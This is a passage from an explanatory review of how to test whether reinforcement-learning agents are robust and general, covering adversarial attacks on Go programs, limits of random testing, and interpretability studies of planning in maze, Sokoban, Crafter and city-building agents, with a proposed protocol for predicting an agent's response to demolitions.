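If a policy falls too far short of perfect play in a single state, it is not general over any set of states that includes that one, however well it does elsewhere. The failure counts only if better play was possible. The runner that could not see its attacker showed that better play was possible in Gleave and colleagues' experiments, and the novice who beat the ring attacker showed the same in Go.

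A failed attack is much weaker evidence. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the *exploitability* of a policy π is the amount by which the best possible attacker beats the result of perfect play on both sides:

$$E(\pi) = \max_{\pi_\alpha} U(\pi_\alpha, \pi) - v \;\ge\; U(\hat\pi_\alpha, \pi) - v$$

Here $U$ is the attacker's expected result, $v$ is its result if both sides play perfectly, and $\hat\pi_\alpha$ is an attacker that someone has found. A successful attack puts a lower bound on exploitability. Exploitability may still be high after a failed attack, because a better attacker may exist.

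In three of the nine rounds of attack and defence, the attacker did rather badly against the defender it had trained to beat. The attacker from the last round later beat all three of those defenders. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck in training. When an attacker gets stuck in this way, its victim looks safer than it is.

Random tests at least give a statistical upper limit on the failure rate. If an agent recovers from all $n$ randomly chosen disruptions, its failure rate for disruptions of that kind is below about $3/n$, with 95 per cent confidence. After 1,000 recoveries, the limit is 0.3 per cent. An agent that fails once in 1,000 cases on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of passing all 1,000 tests. The limit also does not apply to an opponent who deliberately causes the rare case every time.

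The same arithmetic explains how KataGo could be superhuman on average and still have a fatal weakness. Suppose a fraction $f$ of its games contains a ring. Its overall win rate is

$$W = (1-f)\,w_{\text{other}} + f\,w_{\text{ring}}$$

where $w_{\text{ring}}$ and $w_{\text{other}}$ are its win rates in games with and without rings. A comment in *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack, estimates that such positions originally made up much less than a few tenths of a per cent of self-play. If $f$ is 0.1 per cent, losing every game with a ring costs KataGo at most 0.1 percentage points. Training therefore has almost no incentive to correct the fault, and an ordinary opponent will hardly ever run into it. An attacker who can force a ring in every game raises $f$ to 1, and $W$ falls to $w_{\text{ring}}$.

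KataGo remains extremely hard to beat by ordinary means. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, won two out of three games against it with a head start of two stones. According to the Hong Kong report *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (信報, 2026), that head start gave Shin a 99 per cent chance of winning at the start of the deciding game. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, and the game was mostly a quiet contest for territory. Pelrine had used the ring attack to beat an earlier KataGo-based program after giving it a head start of nine stones.

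## Looking inside the network for the cause of a recovery

A human attack can show that an agent recovers, but the same recovery may have different causes. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes this limit for robots: a person can see a gripper close short of a bowl without seeing why. Suppose a player bulldozes a power plant and the agent builds another. At least three kinds of policy would do this:

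- *Local rule.* The network responds to a small patch of the map in the same way everywhere, for example by putting a plant beside any zone without power.
- *Remembered sequence.* The agent learned an order of building in training. If the network has no memory, each map has to serve as the cue for the next build, as in the five-tile routine.
- *Plan.* Before acting, the network works out several future builds and where they would lead.

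These policies should respond differently to other kinds of damage:

| | Damage near the place to build | Damage far from it | Unfamiliar damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local rule | Repairs it in the same way anywhere on the map | No response until some sign of it reaches the patch | Copes if the patch still looks familiar |
| Remembered sequence | Resumes if the map resembles a stage of the sequence | The same, since distance makes no difference | Stalls or continues with the wrong build |
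| Plan | Repairs it, perhaps with a new layout | Changes its next builds at once | Copes if the plan takes in what has changed |

The loss of a power plant is a poor test of whether an agent is following a local rule or a plan, because every zone that loses power is a local sign of the loss. Earle points out that an agent with a narrow view can even use the map as an external memory. The near end of a wire connected to a distant plant shows whether the plant still supplies power.

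A better test would use damage that leaves no such sign. In the Power Puzzle, where the agent can't build over anything, a player could put a row of parks halfway between the plant and a distant zone. An agent following a local rule would run its wire up to the parks before turning, while one with a plan would route the wire around them from the start.

### Taking the fractal network apart

Earle's main network contains short-sighted and far-sighted parts that can play separately. It grows from one layer with a 3 × 3 filter. Each expansion stacks two copies of the network so far, adds a single new layer as a bypass beside them, and averages the two outputs. If $N_k$ is the number of layers after $k$ expansions, counting the original layer as the first, then

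$$N_1 = 1, \qquad N_{k+1} = 2N_k + 1$$

Five expansions give 31 layers, arranged in five *columns*, or separate routes from input to output, with 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 layers. Each layer extends the receptive field by one tile in every direction, so a column of $n$ layers has a receptive field $2n+1$ tiles wide. The deepest column can relate opposite corners of a 16 × 16 map, but not of a 32 × 32 map.

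During training, Earle randomly switched off parts of the network so that each column had to learn to play alone. The columns did very differently when each had its own weights:

| Depth | Receptive field | City | Power Puzzle | Game of Life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 33 × 33 | Worst | Best column, behind the whole network | Ahead of the two shallowest |
| 8 | 17 × 17 | In between | Second-best column | Beat one of the two simple networks |
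| 4 | 9 × 9 | In between | Did almost nothing useful | Ahead of the two shallowest |
| 2 | 5 × 5 | In between | Did almost nothing useful | Among the two worst |
| 1 | 3 × 3 | Best | Did almost nothing useful | Among the two worst |

Earle also tried sharing weights between layers. A 3 × 3 layer with 32 input and 32 output channels has 9,216 weights, excluding the constant terms, so 31 layers with separate weights have about 286,000. Sharing within each column reduces this to five sets of weights, or about 46,000. Sharing between columns as well leaves a single set of 9,216. The deepest column then applies the same neighbourhood rule sixteen times before the agent acts, much like sixteen ticks of the Game of Life.

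In the city, sharing within columns badly hurt the deepest column. Sharing between columns made the deepest one much more successful and raised the network's best performance. Earle suggests that the agent benefited from applying its local strategies with a wider view. In the Power Puzzle, sharing made the columns better able to perform on their own but slightly worsened the whole network's performance. In the Game of Life, it hurt most of the columns.

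The city results suggest that recovery comes from local rules. After a blackout, the best column's 3 × 3 patch still shows which zones lack power, so one layer could be enough to make the agent build a new plant. But Earle scored the columns in undisturbed play and does not report attacking a city that a single column was building.

It is also hard to interpret a column's failure when it runs alone. The depth-4 column had a wider view than the two simple networks that did fairly well in the Power Puzzle, yet it did almost nothing. Earle thinks the shallow columns had adapted to the rest of the network. A column may therefore contribute to a joint decision even if it can't play by itself.

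A network could also plan by applying local rules. Earle notes that a cellular automaton, like the Game of Life but with a different rule, can solve the Power Puzzle. A network that repeats one layer can implement this automaton with hand-chosen weights, although the only version Earle found needs an unusual activation function. In principle, a deep column could work the same way, finding a whole route before placing the first wire. To find out whether a trained network does this, a researcher has to examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output.

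### Moving the goal inside a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

They first tried to predict this choice from the maze alone, using about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes fork at some square. Using three distances, they predicted the agent's choice correctly 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing the cheese. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. It improved the predictions even after they accounted for the number of steps, although an ideal maze-solver would generally consider only steps.

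About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers. Mini and colleagues found 11 grids that appeared to track the cheese, and replaced their contents with values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most probable action at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action changed in 11 per cent. The grids therefore affect the choice mainly through the cheese's position, but they also carry some other information.

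Setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. The researchers measured this by calculating the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step along the shortest path to the target. On 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, it averaged 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. If every step on a ten-step path had these probabilities, the agent would walk straight to the target 1.3 and 2.6 per cent of the time, respectively.

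Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of locating cheese. The researchers would have missed this if they had edited only its activations. The experiments show that the agent has a goal that researchers can move by editing the network, but not that the agent plans its route in advance.

### Reading and changing plans in Sokoban

The evidence for plans is stronger in Sokoban, where an agent can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent whose network has three layers, runs each layer three times per move, and keeps a memory between moves. The agent had learned by trial and error, with no built-in model of the game.

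The researchers trained linear probes, which are classifiers that predict from a weighted sum of activations. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes predicted far more accurately from the network's activations than from the board. When they made the agent stand still for its first five moves, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was still improving a plan.

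As with the physical properties in the Rubik's Cube hand's memory, information can be readable without affecting what the agent does. To test whether it did, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route, and edited the activations to try to make the agent choose the long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the required direction at the start of the long route. The routes were for the agent in 200 levels and for a box in the other 200. As a control, they added random patterns of similar strength.

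| Layer edited | Agent took the long route | With random patterns | Box took the long route | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results varied widely between random patterns, except for boxes in the third layer, where the contrast was clearest. The agent's later moves depended on the plan that the probes had decoded.

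Bush and colleagues also changed the board during play. When they added a wall across the planned route, the decoded plan switched to another route within a few moves. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed only in some levels. They suspect that the network stops searching once it has a complete route. An agent with a plan could therefore recover from an attack but ignore a helpful change, such as a ready-made road. Bush and colleagues present these cases as examples and don't count how often each outcome occurred.

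Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a closely related network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and found a plan inside it that predicted the agent's moves about 50 steps ahead. The agent sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which would probably look like wasted moves to an observer but gave the network more time to compute. Earle's network has no memory, so it could not use such a delay to continue a calculation.

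Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then traced how the network builds its plan. They found 59 "path channels", in which a high value on a square means that the agent or a box will later leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by only 10.5 per cent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the gap isn't just due to the number of channels erased.

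The network builds its plan by applying local rules repeatedly. Its 3 × 3 filters extend each path forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path hits a wall, the wall produces a negative value, which the same filters pass back along the path. This weakens the path until another route can take over. To test this, the researchers searched 512 levels for moments when part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value, and made that value positive. This stopped the weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases in the channels for distant moves, and in 48.9 per cent in the channels for the next few moves.

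Another experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues shows how misleading behaviour can be. The network normally picks whichever path connects first. This is usually the shortest, so an observer would assume that the agent compares lengths. But when the researchers placed two unfinished paths in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target, the agent took the longer one.

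They also learned why the agent failed on some larger levels. It had trained on 10 × 10 boards, and on larger ones its planned paths faded after 10 to 15 squares. It failed on one type of zigzag level above 15 × 15. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, the agent solved such levels up to 25 × 25. A much stronger boost could leave the plan stuck in a loop. Earle's agents may similarly have had sound rules but failed on large maps because their signals did not travel far enough. Bulldozing a power plant wouldn't strengthen those signals, but it could create a problem that short-range signals can solve.

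Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kind of channels and filters in four more training runs, but they studied only one network design and one game. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a ResNet, a different type of network that has no memory between moves. Earle's network could therefore have a plan too, but it would have to work the plan out again at every step.

### Newer work on values and world models

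An agent could also have learned what makes a situation valuable without planning a route to it. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, examined this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They changed one or two features of a saved game at a time and recorded the network's value estimate. For each change, they had specified which version should get the higher value.

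A diamond is useful only to a player with an iron pickaxe. Of the four combinations of having or lacking each item, the network valued having both most highly in 95.61 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It made the same distinction for iron and a stone pickaxe in 87.67 per cent of cases. It valued a ripe plant above an unripe one in 99.31 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

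The network also used the player's inventory as a rough measure of how far the episode had progressed. Replacing an early inventory with a late one lowered its value estimate in 89.1 per cent of tests, because a player with many items has usually collected most of the available rewards. Accurate value estimates did not ensure good play. The agent collected a diamond in only 35 per cent of episodes, and 69 per cent ended when it walked into lava, which carried no penalty. Similarly, a city agent might give a low value to a blacked-out city but not build a new power plant.

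*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the behaviour and the activations of a language model moving around a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to the agent's performance. But when the grid contained a key and no door, the agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Probes recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the agent's next moves from its activations. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone is not enough to judge goal-directedness, because an agent may fail for lack of skill, or do the right thing in pursuit of a different goal.

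Two theoretical results suggest that some agents must contain a model of their world. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) proves this for value-based agents trained on a sufficiently rich set of reward functions, and gives a method for extracting the model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends a similar result to agents that act partly at random. Neither result establishes that Earle's agents contain a world model, because they trained on a single reward function and an attack is meant to test whether they are general.

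### How importance maps can mislead

An importance map highlights the parts of the input that most affect a network's choice. Blüml and colleagues warn that such a map shows where the decisive information is but not how the network uses it, so it could not expose the Pong agent's shortcut. Bush and colleagues avoided these maps because interpreting them can be subjective.

A small calculation shows how two different rules can produce the same map. Let $z$ be 1 if a tile has a zone and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p$ be 1 if the tile has power. Suppose one agent scores the option of building a plant nearby with $f$, and another with $g$:

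$$f = z(1-p), \qquad g = 1-p$$

The agent with $f$ wants a plant only where a zone lacks power. The agent with $g$ wants one wherever there is no power, even on empty land. Many importance maps use the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each input. In a working city, where $z = p = 1$, both rules have the same gradient:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial g}{\partial z} = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial p} = \frac{\partial g}{\partial p} = -1$$

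Both maps highlight power but not the zone, although $f$ depends on the zone. If a player removes both the plant and the zone, $f$ gives 0 and $g$ gives 1, so the two agents behave differently. The maps don't show this difference because they describe the effect of small changes to the current state, and a demolition is a large change.

### Predicting the response before demolishing anything

In a combined test, the researcher would predict from the network's internals how an agent will respond to a demolition, then carry out the demolition. The 100 saved cities from the recovery protocol would be enough for a first attempt, with half used to study the agents and half to test the predictions.

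1. *Study the network.* In the first 50 cities, the researcher trains probes to predict what the agent will build on each tile during the next 20 steps. The same kind of probe, trained on the map itself, serves as the baseline. The researcher also looks for activations that change when a zone loses power.
2. *Write down a prediction.* For each of the other 50 cities, the researcher chooses a demolition and predicts whether the agent will build a new plant within 50 steps, and in which quarter of the map.
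3. *Edit the activations.* In one copy of the city, the plant stays in place, but the researcher replaces the activations linked to power with values from a blacked-out city. If they trigger rebuilding, the agent should now build a plant that it doesn't need.
4. *Demolish the plant.* In another copy, the researcher removes the plant, lets the agent continue, and compares the result with the prediction.

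The researcher must not run the network on the damaged map before making the prediction. If the agent always takes its most probable action, running the network would show exactly what it will build next without explaining why.

The prediction also has to beat a simple guess, such as that the new plant will go where the old one stood. If $h$ is the share of correct predictions, the gain is

$$G = \frac{h_{\text{internal}} - h_{\text{guess}}}{1 - h_{\text{guess}}}$$

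A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on the guess. By the same measure, predictions based on the three distances in the maze study scored 0.38 relative to always guessing the cheese.

If demolishing the plant triggers rebuilding more reliably than editing the activations, the researcher has probably missed part of the mechanism, as happened with the cheese. Repeating the demolition with only one column switched on would test the local-rule explanation. If the column of depth 1 still rebuilds the city, the recovery doesn't need a long-range plan. If only the deepest column rebuilds it, the agent may have a plan or may just need a wider view, and the row of parks in the Power Puzzle could help decide which.

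The researcher should then predict the agent's response to a kind of damage that the study did not use, such as the loss of every road in one district. Distances between network activations, which the Amidar experiments used, could help the researcher pick a case far from anything in training. A description that works only for missing power plants may only summarize how the agent reacts to them.
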